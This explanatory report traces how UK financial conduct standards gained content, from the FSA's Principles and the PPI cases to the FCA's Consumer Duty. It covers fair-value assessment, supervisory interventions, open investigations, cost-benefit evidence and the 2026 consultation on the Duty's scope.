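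The FSA had to show that a firm was at fault before punishing it under a Principle, so a firm that could not have foreseen the regulator's reading had a good defence. Firms have less protection when the issue is compensation, because the ombudsman asks what would be fair to both sides and does not have to find the firm at fault. After the banks began their case, the FSA softened its position slightly, saying that a sale with one of the common failings usually involved a breach but that firms still had to consider all the circumstances.

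### What the ombudsman thinks is fair

The ombudsman applies a "fair and reasonable" test that takes account of the law, the regulator's rules and guidance, codes of practice and good industry practice at the time, but none of these determines its decision. In 2008 the Court of Appeal held that the ombudsman need not follow the common law, according to the New Law Journal's *R (on the application of Heather Moor & Edgecomb Ltd) v Financial Ombudsman Service* (2008).

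The ombudsman therefore has more freedom than the regulator. The FSA accepted that it could not use a Principle to contradict a detailed rule. Ouseley held that the ombudsman could uphold a complaint even where a Principle contradicted a rule, if it thought the Principle should prevail in that case. The banks wanted him to say that this was lawful only in exceptional cases. He expected such cases to be rare, but said that if such a decision was lawful, the ombudsman could make it as often as the circumstances justified.

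But Ouseley insisted that an ombudsman who finds against a firm that followed the relevant detailed rules must acknowledge that it followed them and explain why it must still pay. He had seen several PPI decisions in which the ombudsman referred to the Principles in general terms without saying whether the firm had broken a specific rule. If those firms had obeyed the rules, he provisionally thought the reasoning was legally inadequate. Clear reasons matter to other firms as well as the losing one, because they can learn much more from a decision that separates breach of a rule from breach of a Principle than from a statement that the sale was unfair.

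The government's bill to reform the ombudsman, which was still before Parliament in late November 2026, would remove much of this freedom by protecting firms that had met the relevant FCA rules. The bank in the refund example would then win if only the detailed insurance rules counted as relevant, but it could still lose if Principle 7 counted too, since the Principles are themselves rules. The reform's effect on cases like PPI therefore depends heavily on how ministers use their planned power to treat the Principles and the Consumer Duty differently.

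### Why customers cannot sue

The FSA chose to bar customers from suing for breach of a Principle, and explained why in a 1998 consultation. It had designed the Principles as statements of what it expected from firms, "not as a set of legal rights at large". If private lawsuits became the main way of interpreting them, the courts might adopt readings that did not fit the FSA's other rules and its approach to supervision. The FSA would also have to keep intervening in other people's cases to defend its view.

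The banks suggested instead that private claims were excluded because the Principles were too general for courts to apply. Ouseley was not persuaded, since some of the Principles are no broader than ideas judges use every day, such as reasonable care. The exclusion was a decision about who should control how the Principles were interpreted. The FCA also excluded private claims under the Consumer Duty, after consulting on whether to allow them.

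For most customers the ombudsman is a good substitute for a court. The exclusion matters more when a firm has failed, because the industry's compensation scheme for customers of insolvent firms covers only claims they could have won in court. If the pensioner's lender has collapsed and his only complaint is that it breached Principle 6, he may get nothing, even if the ombudsman has already decided in his favour.

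The exclusion also gives the regulator great influence over what becomes law. A customer who thinks the FCA reads Principle 6 too narrowly cannot ask a judge for a broader reading and has to find another law to rely on. Firms can at least contest a fine or seek judicial review when they think the regulator has gone too far.

### Unfair relationships

Section 140A of the Consumer Credit Act 1974 lets a court intervene if the relationship between a lender and a borrower is unfair to the borrower, whether because of the agreement's terms or how the lender has behaved. This test is as open-ended as Principle 6, but the courts decide what it means, and borrowers can bring claims under it.

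In 2006 Susan Plevin borrowed £34,000 from Paragon Personal Finance and paid £5,780 for payment protection insurance (PPI). Nobody told her that £4,150 of this, or 71.8%, was commission for Paragon and the broker. The FSA's insurance rules did not require the lender to disclose the commission. In *Harrison v Black Horse*, the Court of Appeal had already treated compliance with those rules as a strong reason to find a lender's relationship with a borrower fair.

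The Supreme Court overruled that decision in *Plevin v Paragon Personal Finance* in 2014. It held that the regulator's rules were some evidence of the proper standard, but that a relationship could be unfair even if the lender had broken none of them. The court reasoned that at some point a commission becomes so large that the relationship cannot be fair if the borrower does not know about it. It did not say where that point was, but thought the commission in Plevin's case was well beyond it.

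This applied to price, which Treating Customers Fairly had largely left out. The borrower with a safe job may understand what his policy covers and still not know that most of his £20 a month goes to the lender. If he had known, he might have asked for a lower price or decided not to buy the policy.

Lenders then needed a figure, and the FCA supplied one in rules that took effect in 2017. It told firms handling PPI complaints to presume that a relationship was unfair if undisclosed commission exceeded 50% of the premium, and to refund the excess. For a policy like Plevin's, the refund would be £1,260 plus interest. The regulator had turned the court's reasoning about unfairness in one extreme case into a number that a clerk could apply to millions of policies. A firm whose commission was 49% could now be fairly confident of its position, although the Supreme Court had never said that 49%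 was fair.

In August 2025 the Supreme Court applied the same section to car loans. It rejected the argument that car dealers who arrange finance owe their customers a duty of loyalty, which would have made almost any secret commission unlawful. But it upheld the claim of one borrower, Marcus Johnson, whose dealer had received a commission of £1,650.95 from the lender, FirstRand. This was a quarter of the sum he had borrowed and 55% of the total charge for credit. The documents also gave the false impression that the dealer was choosing from a panel of lenders, when FirstRand had the right of first refusal. The court ordered FirstRand to pay Johnson the amount of the commission with interest. It judged fairness on all the facts, including the size of the commission, what the borrower had been told and how well he could be expected to understand it.

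Millions of other borrowers had loans that resembled Johnson's to some degree, and the courts could not have examined them one at a time. In October 2025 the FCA proposed a compulsory compensation scheme under section 404, the power the FSA had declined to use for PPI. It estimated that about 14 million agreements were unfair and that lenders would pay around £8.2 billion, or roughly £700 for each agreement.

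The FCA could not have based such a scheme on Principle 6. Section 404 lets it compel a whole industry to pay customers only for losses for which a court would give them a remedy, and the regulator had barred private claims for breach of the Principles. Losses from an unfair relationship qualify because Parliament allowed borrowers to sue.

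## How has the Consumer Duty been given its content?

The Consumer Duty came into force on 31 July 2023 for products on sale and a year later for closed products, which firms have stopped selling but customers still hold. Its central sentence, Principle 12, requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers. "Good outcomes" is no more exact than the "fairly" in Treating Customers Fairly (TCF). Under TCF, the FSA explained its Principle mostly through informal publications, whereas the FCA has written much of its explanation into binding rules. Those rules also contain vague words, which the FCA has been explaining by the FSA's methods of publishing examples, talking with firms, and putting pressure on those that fall behind.

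### From Principle 12 to the guidance

| Layer | Content | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Principle 12 | Act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers | Rule |
| Three cross-cutting obligations | Act in good faith; avoid causing foreseeable harm; enable and support customers to pursue their financial objectives | Rules, with examples as guidance |
| Four outcomes | Products and services; price and value; consumer understanding; consumer support | Rules and guidance |
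| General provisions | How to interpret the Duty; monitoring; board reports; redress | Rules and guidance |
| FG22/5 | The FCA's view of how firms might comply | Guidance outside the Handbook |

The three middle layers make up the FCA's *PRIN 2A The Consumer Duty*, a Handbook chapter with well over a hundred numbered paragraphs, some of them quite specific. In one, an example of bad faith is doing the same job faster when it benefits the firm than when it benefits the customer, without a good reason. A lender that sells job-loss cover in five minutes but takes five weeks to cancel it would struggle to justify the difference. Under another, firms should not keep callers waiting much longer to cancel a product than to buy one.

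The chapter also limits the Duty. A firm must avoid foreseeable harm, but it need not prevent all harm. A mortgage, for example, always carries a risk of repossession. A firm may let customers take such a risk if it reasonably believes they understand and accept it. This clearly does not excuse the job-loss cover held by the pensioner. The policy could never have paid him, so he did not accept a risk that it might not pay, and the lender could have foreseen the problem by asking whether he had a job.

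Under a rule in the FCA's *PRIN 2A.2 Cross-cutting obligations*, the three obligations "exhaust what is required under Principle 12". A firm that has met all three has therefore done enough to satisfy the Principle, and the FCA can't hold some further idea of a good outcome against it. Ouseley had looked for this kind of clear wording in the payment protection insurance (PPI) case. But the FCA declined to make its rules on the four outcomes exhaustive in the same way. They help to define the cross-cutting obligations, but a firm could follow every rule about leaflets and call centres and still breach those obligations by acting in bad faith.

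The whole Duty is subject to a test of reasonableness. Firms, the FCA and any tribunal must interpret it by the standard that could reasonably be expected of a prudent firm selling the same product and taking appropriate account of its customers' needs. This protects a firm whose customers do badly despite its best efforts. It also makes evidence of what prudent firms do very important, and the FCA collects and publishes most of that evidence.

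Principles 6 and 7 do not apply where the Duty does, so the old requirement to treat customers fairly no longer covers most dealings with the public. The FCA describes the Duty as "higher and more exacting". Guidance on the old Principles remains relevant, but mainly for identifying breaches. Conduct that would have breached Principle 6 is likely to breach the Duty, but following the old guidance is not enough on its own to show compliance. In June 2026 the FCA's *Targeted Clarifications of Handbook Materials Instrument 2026* (2026) revoked one of the main pieces of guidance left from the Treating Customers Fairly years, which explained how providers and distributors should share responsibility for fair treatment.

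The bottom layer is the FCA's *FG22/5 Final non-Handbook Guidance for firms on the Consumer Duty* (2022), which came out a year before the Duty took effect and has separate chapters on the cross-cutting obligations and the outcomes. It doesn't bind firms, but the FCA's usual promise to firms that follow its general guidance applies.

### What Treating Customers Fairly lacked

A compliance officer in 2006 would have recognised three of the Consumer Duty's four outcomes. The price and value outcome was new, as were many of the requirements for firms to check their own results.

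A binding rule now requires monitoring, an area where most of the firms the FSA assessed in 2008 fell short. A firm must be able to tell whether its products meet customers' needs and give fair value, and whether customers get the information and support they need. It must also identify any group of customers that does worse than another group with the same product, find out why, and act. A lender would now break this rule if its board saw that 95% of sales were suitable and looked no further, when most of the unsuitable sales were to pensioners.

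At least once a year, the board must approve a report on the outcomes customers are getting. It must also confirm whether it is satisfied that the firm is complying with the Duty, and check that the firm's future strategy is consistent with the Duty. The directors must therefore record a conclusion, which makes it harder for them to claim later that they didn't know about problems.

Individuals have obligations as well. The vehicle-leasing company Alphabet tells its business partners that the Duty added a sixth conduct rule, which requires almost all staff in regulated firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers. Senior managers must also take reasonable steps over the parts of the business they are responsible for. When misconduct comes to light, the FCA can ask which manager was in charge of the product and what they did about it.

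The Duty also settles an argument from the PPI litigation about customers who had never complained. A firm that finds it has caused foreseeable harm must now remedy it, with compensation where appropriate, even if no customer has complained.

The Duty covers any firm with a material influence on what happens to retail customers, even if it never deals with them directly. If one firm in a chain learns that another may be breaking the Duty, it must tell the FCA. How to divide responsibility along these chains is still unsettled, and the FCA consulted on it in 2026, according to the law firm CMS's *FCA Review*.

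The FCA responded to firms' old complaint about hindsight. Firms have to assess the value of older products only from the start of the Duty, and a firm that makes a single sale and has no further relationship with the customer need not prevent harm that becomes foreseeable only later. These provisions protect firms from being judged on facts they could not have known, but give them much less protection against an interpretation of "fair value" that the FCA publishes after the sale.

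### Is £20 a month a fair price?

Under the Duty, a product gives fair value if what the customer pays is reasonable relative to the benefits they can reasonably expect. The firm that designs the product must consider its quality, its limitations, the total price including any later charges, and whether vulnerable customers are less likely to get fair value. It may also consider its own costs, what competitors charge, and whether something much cheaper would do the same job.

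The calculation below applies the Duty's value rules to job-loss cover to show the general method, using invented figures. In practice, ordinary insurance follows a parallel chapter of the Handbook, PROD 4, instead of those rules.

Suppose 10,000 borrowers each pay £20 a month, or £240 a year, and a successful claim pays £3,000 on average.

| Customers | Number | Claims paid in a year | Average benefit per customer | Benefit as share of price |
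|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent employees, ordinary jobs | 5,000 | 150 | £90 | 37.5% |
| Permanent employees, safe jobs | 3,500 | 35 | £30 | 12.5% |
| Workers on six-month contracts | 1,000 | 15 | £45 | 18.8% |
| Retired | 500 | 0 | £0 | 0% |
| All | 10,000 | 200 | £60 | 25% |

So £60 of each £240 pays claims. Suppose another £40 covers the insurer's administration, £30 is its profit, and £110 goes to the lender as commission.

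The arithmetic doesn't settle whether £240 is reasonable. The rules set no minimum share of premiums that must go on claims, and the insurer has to decide what counts as a benefit. People who never claim still had protection, and no insurer could survive if it paid out everything it collected. A firm may also count non-financial benefits, such as extra help from customer services. But an insurer that could put any figure it liked on peace of mind could justify any price, and a firm may not leave each customer to judge whether the product is fair value.

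The insurer also has to decide which costs justify the price. A lender that only hands over a leaflet will struggle to explain a commission of £110. Under the Duty's rules, a distributor must have enough information to tell whether its own pay stops the product from being fair value. If the commission fell to £30 and the price fell by the same amount, to £160, claims would make up 37.5% of the price instead of 25%.

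A firm also has to decide how finely to divide its customers. Removing the pensioners would raise the overall figure only from 25% to about 26%, so a firm that looked at the average would probably never notice them. If 100 contract workers claimed and the insurer paid only 15 of them, the policy's exclusions would deserve more attention than its price. The borrowers in safe jobs get a third of the average benefit that other permanent employees get for the same price. Insurance is meant to involve some cross-subsidy of this kind, since nobody knows in advance who will lose a job, but the insurer does know each borrower's occupation. Under the guidance, firms should consider whether each group gets fair value, but there is no rule for when to stop dividing. A firm that kept going would end up with thousands of single-customer groups, most of which had never claimed.

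The assessment of value also depends on the period used. A firm must be satisfied that the product will give fair value for a "reasonably foreseeable period". If one year in five brings a recession that triples the number of claims, the five-year average is 280 claims a year, and claims account for 35% of the price. An insurer could use the five-year average in good faith or because it makes the product look better.

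Two prudent insurers could disagree about some of this, such as the price for borrowers in safe jobs. The commission is hard to defend on any approach unless the lender does far more than distribute leaflets. No price would make the policy fair value for the pensioners. The FCA's *Enforcement Watch 2* (2026), a newsletter about its investigations, says that a product which meets none of a customer's needs is unlikely to be fair value "whatever the price".

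Walters (2026), writing for the FCA, accepts that fair value "requires judgement" and describes what the FCA found when it reviewed consumer finance firms. One credit card provider compared what its customers gained from cashback, savings on foreign exchange and other benefits with what they paid in fees and interest. Some firms compared customers by credit risk, how they used the product, or the interest rate they paid. Weaker firms relied on assumptions, scattered their evidence across several documents, or treated all customers as one group.

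Walters advises firms to "show your working". For the insurer, this means recording why it chose its groups and period, and what it would have done if the figures had been bad. A written record lets the FCA see how a firm reached its conclusion and challenge a particular step. But the record doesn't supply the missing standard, and a firm could still write a persuasive defence of a poor product.

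### What firms learned from the 2026 reviews

In a multi-firm review, the FCA examines how different firms handle the same matter and publishes examples of good and poor practice. It lists ten sets of these examples from February 2024 to January 2026, on subjects from complaints to website design. For one set, *Consumer Duty board reports*, the FCA read the first annual reports of 180 firms. Firms had asked the FCA to publish examples more regularly.

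The FCA published three more reviews in 2026, each drawing on a survey of firms. *Consumer understanding* (2026) came out in March and covered 38 firms. A review of products and services followed in July. According to the law firm TLT, it drew on a separate survey of 38 firms in October 2025. *Outcomes monitoring* (2026), published later in July, covered 56 firms.

The March review shows how a firm can turn a vague requirement into a test. The Duty requires communications that customers are likely to understand. One firm tested its product literature on customers in vulnerable circumstances, aiming for them to recall at least 80% of the key points correctly. If they recalled less, it rewrote the text and tested it again. A smaller firm showed a renewal letter to a handful of customers, two of whom had impaired sight, and learned that the layout was hard to follow. It switched to large print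 and added a 100-word summary. Other firms offered sales figures or a lack of complaints as proof that customers had understood. The FCA rejected this evidence, as the FSA had in 2008.

The FCA presented the 80% target as good practice but did not say that 80% was enough or that 75% would have been too little. Other firms may well adopt the figure anyway, because using a number the regulator has praised is safer than defending one of their own. That would be another instance of Black's interpretive paradox.

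On products and services, CMS reports that some firms had drawn up "negative target markets", lists of people for whom a product would be unsuitable. The lender in the running example could have used such a list to keep pensioners off its mailing list. Another firm found that its referral scheme was bringing in customers who then didn't use their accounts, so it replaced the scheme with one that rewarded active use. But several firms could show only that a change had been popular, not that it had left customers better off.

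The monitoring review gives examples of firms acting on what they found, including two that sold high-risk products. One reviewed its rejected applicants, found that some of its marketing partners kept sending people with too little income or savings, and ended two of those partnerships. The other individually reviewed customers who were depositing a lot relative to their declared income, and closed the accounts of those who had borrowed to trade. The FCA published this second example as good practice. It reflects a strong reading of the duty to avoid foreseeable harm, since the customers were adults who presumably wanted to keep trading.

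Many of the failings would have been familiar from the TCF years. Some firms used operational figures, such as the share of reviews completed, as a stand-in for results. Others had set thresholds for complaints or file checks but couldn't say what they were based on. Boards often approved reports without challenging them. After finding that customers had to contact it repeatedly about the same problem, one firm agreed a list of remedies, but later evidence showed that staff were still passing customers between colleagues.

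It is difficult to tell how common any of this was, because the FCA described its findings with words like "some" and "many". Chmiel (2026), in *FCA Points to Account Closures and Affiliate Cuts*, points out that the FCA named none of the 56 firms and gave no breakdown by sector. In 2008 the FSA had at least published a pass rate. Without a pass rate, firms can learn from the examples but can't tell how they compare with their competitors, and nobody outside the FCA can use the reviews to judge whether the Duty is working.

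The examples also have an awkward legal status. The FCA says that they "do not create new regulatory requirements" and that firms need not adopt every one, but it expects firms to assess themselves against the examples. According to Deloitte, "poor practice" in an earlier review of 20 larger insurers meant behaviour that the FCA considered unlikely to meet its expectations under the monitoring rules. A firm can therefore ignore an example of good practice if it has a better idea, but it would be unwise to continue a practice the FCA has called poor.

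The FCA's official position is that firms must find their own way of applying the Duty. Its *Consumer Duty Update* repeats this, but also gives new examples, which it presents as the "extra insight" that the industry had requested. Firms also wanted guidance in the 2000s, and the FCA seems more willing than the FSA was to keep supplying it. The FCA has returned to fair value at least three times, in September 2024, November 2025 and October 2026, as Kaplow's reasoning about common questions would predict.

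### From feedback to investigation

The FCA can put pressure on a single firm in stages. It calls the stages before a formal investigation "assertive supervision". These range from a conversation to a restriction on the firm's business.

| Step | Scale |
|---|---|
| Skilled person reviews that refer to the Duty | About 30 since July 2023 |
| Interventions of all kinds, under all the FCA's rules | 382 in the last financial year |
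| Open investigations into possible breaches of the Duty | 6 in January 2026, 11 in July 2026 |
| Completed enforcement cases under the Duty | None found by early December 2026 |

The FCA's figure of 382 covers all its interventions, not only those in Duty cases. That is roughly one for every 93 firms it supervises, so most firms will go years without one.

Feedback alone is sometimes enough to change a firm's conduct. One platform sold contracts for difference, which are bets on whether the price of something will rise or fall. It was taking on clients from two unauthorised firms under the same control as itself, which sold training and software that gave people a false idea of how much they could make. The FCA was concerned that, by accepting these clients, the platform was exploiting their biases to create demand, which is one of the Handbook's examples of bad faith. The platform stopped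 taking clients from either firm after the FCA raised this concern. On the FCA's reading, a firm can act in bad faith without misleading anyone itself if it profits from customers whom a connected company has misled.

Contract terms can lead to similar talks, though mainly under the Consumer Rights Act 2015. Montgomery (2026), also writing for the FCA, describes a financial adviser who tried to charge a customer £800 for the time spent on the customer's complaint. The FCA thought the charge was unfair under the Act, because it could deter people from complaining, and also inconsistent with the Duty. The adviser changed its contracts. Most people would see that this charge was wrong without a regulator's help, but the case is a clear example of an unreasonable barrier.

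The largest sum in the newsletter came from insurers' valuations of vehicles. When an insurer writes off a car, the owner's payout depends on the insurer's valuation. After the FCA reviewed these valuations, it expected about 270,000 motorists to receive £200 million, or about £740 each. This shows that supervision can produce large-scale compensation without a fine. The case is weaker evidence about the Duty, because the FCA lists it among those where it used either the Duty or rules that work alongside it, and undervaluing a customer's car would also have been hard to reconcile with the old Principle 6.

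If feedback doesn't work, or the FCA wants to know more, it can order a skilled person review. According to the trade body NPA, the FCA ordered one after a whistleblower raised concerns about a firm's leadership and its compliance with the Duty. The law firm Linklaters thinks firms should take the resulting reports very seriously, because the FCA is increasingly willing to base an investigation on the outside expert's findings.

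Restrictions are more drastic. The FCA usually "invites" the firm to agree to a voluntary requirement, but the firm knows that the FCA can impose one if it refuses. One fund manager could not show that its investors were getting fair value, or that it was actively monitoring how they fared. It agreed to accept no new money, launch no new funds and take no fees from its existing funds. A fund manager can't survive long without fees, and the firm is now in liquidation. The firm's inability to show fair value was enough to justify the restriction, so in practice the burden of proof was on the firm.

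The FCA imposed an own-initiative requirement on a claims company that pursued compensation for people with spray-foam insulation in their homes. Its customers may have paid to remove foam without benefiting, and some claims failed after the company submitted documents that may have been false or misleading. The FCA ordered it to stop immediately. Linklaters describes the choice for such firms as "comply or exit", and this company has since given up its authorisation.

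### What the open investigations might settle

The FCA opened its first investigation under the Duty in August 2024, a year after the Duty came into force. It investigates when it suspects serious misconduct and thinks a case would deter other firms. By January 2026 it had six investigations open, all about fair value, according to Linklaters' *FCA enforcement of the Consumer Duty*. By July it had 11, some of which concern claims handling, misleading promotions or poor service.

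One case involves a small independent financial adviser that may have broken the Duty by failing to assess whether its customers got fair value, or failing to document the assessment. The firm has agreed to several restrictions and to stop its regulated work. Its customers may have received good advice at a reasonable price, but the obligation to assess value is separate from the obligation to provide it, so a firm could breach the first while meeting the second. This is a little odd for a regime about outcomes. In 2008 the FSA criticised firms for confusing processes with results, and now the FCA may penalise a firm for a missing process. The FCA's best defence is that an adviser who never checks its prices against its services can give good value only by luck.

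The FCA is investigating whether a firm "hollowed out" a travel insurance policy by reducing its features. Suppose a £50 policy covers cancellation, medical bills and lost luggage, and the insurer drops the luggage cover without lowering the price. Under the Duty's definition of value, this has the same effect as a price rise, even if the new leaflet describes the policy accurately and some customers never miss the cover. Supervisors had already intervened over customers' understanding, their needs and the policy's value. The FCA also opened an investigation because the issues were serious and it wanted to examine the practice fully, which might lead to a public finding and deter other insurers.

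A finding in that case could clarify, for example, how much insurers may remove from a policy before they have to lower the price or warn existing customers. Some of the other investigations are less likely to clarify the Duty. One concerns a claims company that may have signed people up without their consent, and the allegations include forged signatures. Any rulebook would forbid forgery, so honest firms would learn very little from a penalty about what counts as a good outcome, though it would deter dishonest firms.

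The FCA's preference for supervision has its critics. In September 2025 the consumer group Which? made a formal complaint about home and travel insurance, using a statutory power to raise problems across a whole market. Among other things, it accused the FCA of using its enforcement powers too little despite clear evidence of breaches. According to Linklaters, the FCA replied with examples of harm it had dealt with in other ways. One insurer had rejected an unusually high number of claims. Through meetings and requests for information, the FCA traced the problem to an outside company that handled the claims, and the insurer promised audits and better management information. By July 2026 the FCA was nevertheless investigating three home and travel insurers, after its own review of the industry's claims handling.

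Supervisors can stop harm in weeks or months, long before an investigation would finish, and the Duty had changed practice in savings accounts, financial advice and one type of car insurance before the FCA announced any investigation. But when a firm agrees to a voluntary requirement, as when it settles a fine, nobody tests the FCA's interpretation of the Duty. The FCA's newsletter describes most of these cases anonymously in a few sentences. A competitor can learn that a fund manager failed to show fair value, but not what fees it charged, what its investors got for them, or what evidence would have satisfied the FCA.

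Three years after the Duty took effect, its meaning therefore comes from guidance, published examples and restrictions that firms have agreed to. The FCA issued 30 final notices and imposed more than £129 million in fines in 2025/26, according to NPA, but it has apparently yet to complete a case under the Duty. No tribunal has decided how a prudent firm should divide its customers into groups or how large a commission makes a product poor value. A firm that thinks the FCA is asking too much can refuse to sign a restriction and challenge an imposed one in the Upper Tribunal. But it would bear the cost and publicity of going first, and if it won, its competitors would benefit from the ruling without sharing the cost.

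## What has the Consumer Duty achieved, and at what cost?

Firms have done a great deal of work under the Consumer Duty, but it is less clear that their customers are better off, and harder still to show that the Duty is the reason. In its July 2022 policy statement introducing the rules, *A new Consumer Duty*, the FCA promised to evaluate the results. Its 2026 consultation paper on the Duty's scope, *Consumer Duty*, was still promising an evaluation. No auditor, parliamentary committee or academic appears to have isolated the Duty's effect.

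### Better reports

Firms' paperwork has improved. In the second annual round of board reports, the FCA saw more formal board review, better action plans and wider use of data, according to A&O Shearman's *UK FCA on consumer duty progress and what comes next* (2026). The depth of analysis still varied. Many boards also kept no adequate record of how they had challenged the evidence, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *FCA publishes observations in relation to Consumer Duty board reports* (2026).

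An improved report doesn't prove that a firm treats its customers better. The law firm Linklaters, commenting on an early review of retail banks in *On Consumer Duty, some inspiration*, pointed out that many of the FCA's criticisms were "about evidence, not conduct in itself". A bank could answer such criticism by documenting what it already did. In its summary of the FCA's review of products and services, CMS notes that firms that did change their products often couldn't show that customers had benefited.

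Before the Duty began, some firms warned that it would lead them to withdraw products, which might hurt vulnerable customers. The FCA replied that this would happen only in extreme cases and that competitors would fill any gap. Nobody seems to have published a count of withdrawals, and a count would not show whether they hurt customers. A lender that stops selling job-loss cover spares pensioners a policy that is useless to them, but it may also deprive contract workers of a useful one.

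### Savings, cars and surveys

The largest benefit the FCA claims is higher interest on easy-access savings accounts. It says it has used the Duty to push up rates, and estimates that savers now receive an extra £4 billion a year. About 39 million adults have some kind of savings product, so an equal share would be roughly £100 each a year.

About 270,000 motorists should receive £200 million for undervalued cars, which is a smaller, one-off gain. The FCA attributes it to the Duty "or rules that work alongside it", so the Duty may account for only part of it.

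The FCA tracks outcomes for customers in general through complaints to the ombudsman and its own Financial Lives survey. The FCA's *Putting consumers' needs first* compares 2024 results with a baseline from 2020 or 2021, but the Duty began in July 2023, so 2022 is a more useful starting point.

| Measure | Baseline (2020 or 2021) | 2022 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upheld complaints about unsuitable advice or mis-sold products, excluding PPI | 15,159 | 9,679 | 9,782 |
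| Upheld complaints about charges and pricing | 2,785 | 2,241 | 1,128 |
| Upheld complaints about customer service and administration | 12,830 | 13,092 | 13,791 |
| Adults offered a product they wanted at a price or on terms they felt were "completely unreasonable" | 7% | 10% | 16% |
| Adults who have confidence in the industry | 41% | 41% | 39% |
| Adults who think most financial firms are honest and transparent | 34% | 36% | 36% |

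The FCA marks the first measure, the number of upheld complaints, as improved. The number fell by about a third from 2021, but it was already that low in 2022, before the Duty took effect.

The Duty's best result is the fall in upheld complaints about charges, because price was the main thing it added to Treating Customers Fairly. Ombudsmen upheld half as many of these complaints in 2024 as in 2022, but most of the drop had happened by the end of 2023, when the Duty was five months old. Meanwhile, more people in the survey reported unreasonable prices or terms. The FCA suggests that inflation and the cost of living may explain this. The two results can also both be true, since the survey includes people who turned the offer down and had nothing to take to the ombudsman.

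The FCA says in its 2026 consultation that the Duty has had a positive effect on consumer confidence, but its 2024 survey doesn't support this. Confidence was slightly lower than before the Duty, and among people in vulnerable circumstances it had fallen from 35% in 2020 to 30%. The FCA has no earlier figures to compare on whether customers understand what firms tell them, because it first asked its question about this in 2024.

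### No control group

The Duty came into force on the same day for every firm with products on sale to the public, so there is no similar group of firms without it whose customers could serve as a comparison.

This matters most for the £4 billion. The Bank of England raised its main interest rate from 0.1% in December 2021 to 5.25% in August 2023, and banks would have paid savers more even without the Duty. To find the Duty's share, the FCA would have to estimate how much more. The summary of its consultation gives the total but no such estimate.

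The FCA also had a separate programme to use more data and act sooner. In its 2021 consultation paper, also called *A new Consumer Duty*, it said that nobody should attribute that programme's benefits to the Duty. In practice, the effects of the two are hard to separate. A supervisor might use new data to spot a bank paying a poor rate, then cite the Duty when asking it to pay more. The supervisor might have achieved the same result with that data by citing Principle 6.

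Closed products are the closest thing to a comparison group, because the Duty applied to them a year later than to open products. A researcher could check whether the treatment of customers with closed products lagged behind that of other customers during that year. The test would be rough, because customers with closed products are all long-standing and firms were already preparing for the second deadline.

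Before the Duty began, several consumer organisations asked the FCA to collect regular figures from firms and to say what success would look like. The FCA published some general measures but preferred to ask firms for data when it needed them rather than require regular reporting. This spared firms some cost but made the Duty much harder to evaluate.

### What firms spend

In 2021 the FCA estimated that firms would spend between £688.6 million and £2.4 billion preparing for the Duty, and then £74.0 million to £176.2 million a year. It did not estimate the benefits in money, because the Duty was so broad and aimed to prevent harm that had not yet happened. Instead it pointed to earlier reforms, such as its rules on home and motor insurance pricing, which it had expected to save customers between £4.2 billion and £11.2 billion over ten years.

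Several respondents thought this made it hard to judge whether the Duty was worth having. Some firms also said the cost estimates were too low, and the FCA replied that none of them had supplied a detailed breakdown of their own costs. The trade body TISA was disappointed that the FCA did not revisit its analysis before making the final rules.

In a report for the FCA's Practitioner Panel, economists at Frontier expected costs to rise in the short run even for firms that already met the new standard, because they would still have to check their products and documents against it and build systems to produce the evidence. Much of the cost of the Duty therefore comes from demonstrating compliance, which firms must pay for whether or not their customers needed better treatment.

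The 2026 consultation updates the annual estimates for each size of firm. The totals in the last column are these estimates multiplied by the number of firms.

| Size of firm | Number | Yearly cost per firm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 241 | £29,200–£57,300 | £7m–£14m |
| Medium | 1,317 | £20,300–£39,700 | £27m–£52m |
| Small | 34,450 | £900–£2,400 | £31m–£83m |
| All | 36,008 | | £65m–£149m |

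These figures are the 2021 estimates adjusted for inflation, and the FCA did not replace them with what firms had spent. The estimates for large firms look low. A bank with millions of customers has to monitor results for different groups, test its letters and prepare evidence for its board, and £57,300 would pay for perhaps one experienced compliance officer.

Even so, the Duty would have covered its costs if it caused only a small share of the £4 billion. On the highest of the 2021 estimates, compliance costs all firms together about £416 million a year, including running costs and the £2.4 billion of preparation spread over ten years. If the Duty caused just over a tenth of the £4 billion, savers gained more than that. The country isn't richer by the same amount, because the banks lost what savers gained. But the FCA said in 2021 that part of the Duty's purpose was to move money from firms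 to customers who were getting poor value.

The FCA also argued that a new duty would save firms some money. Without one, it said, it might have had to raise its expectations under Principle 6, exposing firms to complaints about past sales. Firms had reason to fear this after the payment protection insurance case.

### How a retail duty reached wholesale markets

The Duty protects retail customers, but it covers any firm that can materially influence outcomes for them. For example, an investment bank might sell a derivative to a fund manager, who puts it in a fund for the public. The bank doesn't deal with the fund's savers, but the derivative's terms affect what they get. The bank can treat itself as outside the Duty only if it satisfies itself that its influence is not material, and it may have to do this again for the next product. It would break the Duty if it wrongly decided that it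 was outside, but would only waste money if it applied the Duty unnecessarily.

Many wholesale firms chose to waste the money, as Black's compliance paradox would predict. Other firms' caution added to the work. A retail firm that must show fair value asks its suppliers for information, and they may ask theirs. Some firms also thought the requirement to report others' possible breaches meant they had to "police" their business partners and tell the FCA about every disagreement.

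The Duty also caused a problem for firms with customers abroad. It applies wherever the FCA's rules for a sector apply, and the FCA's investment rules can cover a British firm's overseas business. A firm serving savers in another country could therefore have to comply with both the Duty and the local regulator's rules.

It is hard to say how much all this cost. The FCA's evidence comes mainly from firms and trade bodies, which have an interest in lighter regulation, although the FCA says its own supervisory work supports their account. It classes only 1,157 of the roughly 36,000 firms under the Duty as wholesale financial markets firms, but these matter a great deal to the government because London still competes with New York for their business.

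### From the Chancellor's request to CP26/23

In her Mansion House speech of July 2025, the Chancellor asked the FCA to deal with these concerns. The request was part of a package of financial changes called the Leeds Reforms, according to Linklaters' *Consumer Duty refined* (2026). In September the FCA replied with a plan to consult on removing foreign customers from the Duty's scope, defining that scope more clearly, and letting firms rely on one another. It also said it would consider exempting firms from parts of the Duty that other rules already covered.

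The consultation, CP26/23, opened on 29 June 2026 and closed on 18 September. The FCA expects to make final rules in the first quarter of 2027. The table lists the main proposals, and Freshfields' *Consumer Duty* (2026) explains them in more detail.

| Subject | Now | Proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Customers abroad | Covered wherever the FCA's sector rules apply | Not covered, with exceptions such as UK pensions and members of the armed forces posted overseas |
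| Market making, off-the-shelf derivatives, and custody of assets without retail contact | Each firm judges whether it has material influence | Outside the Duty |
| Several firms design one product | They agree and document how to share responsibility | Firms with "substantive control" have the full duties and the others have lighter ones |
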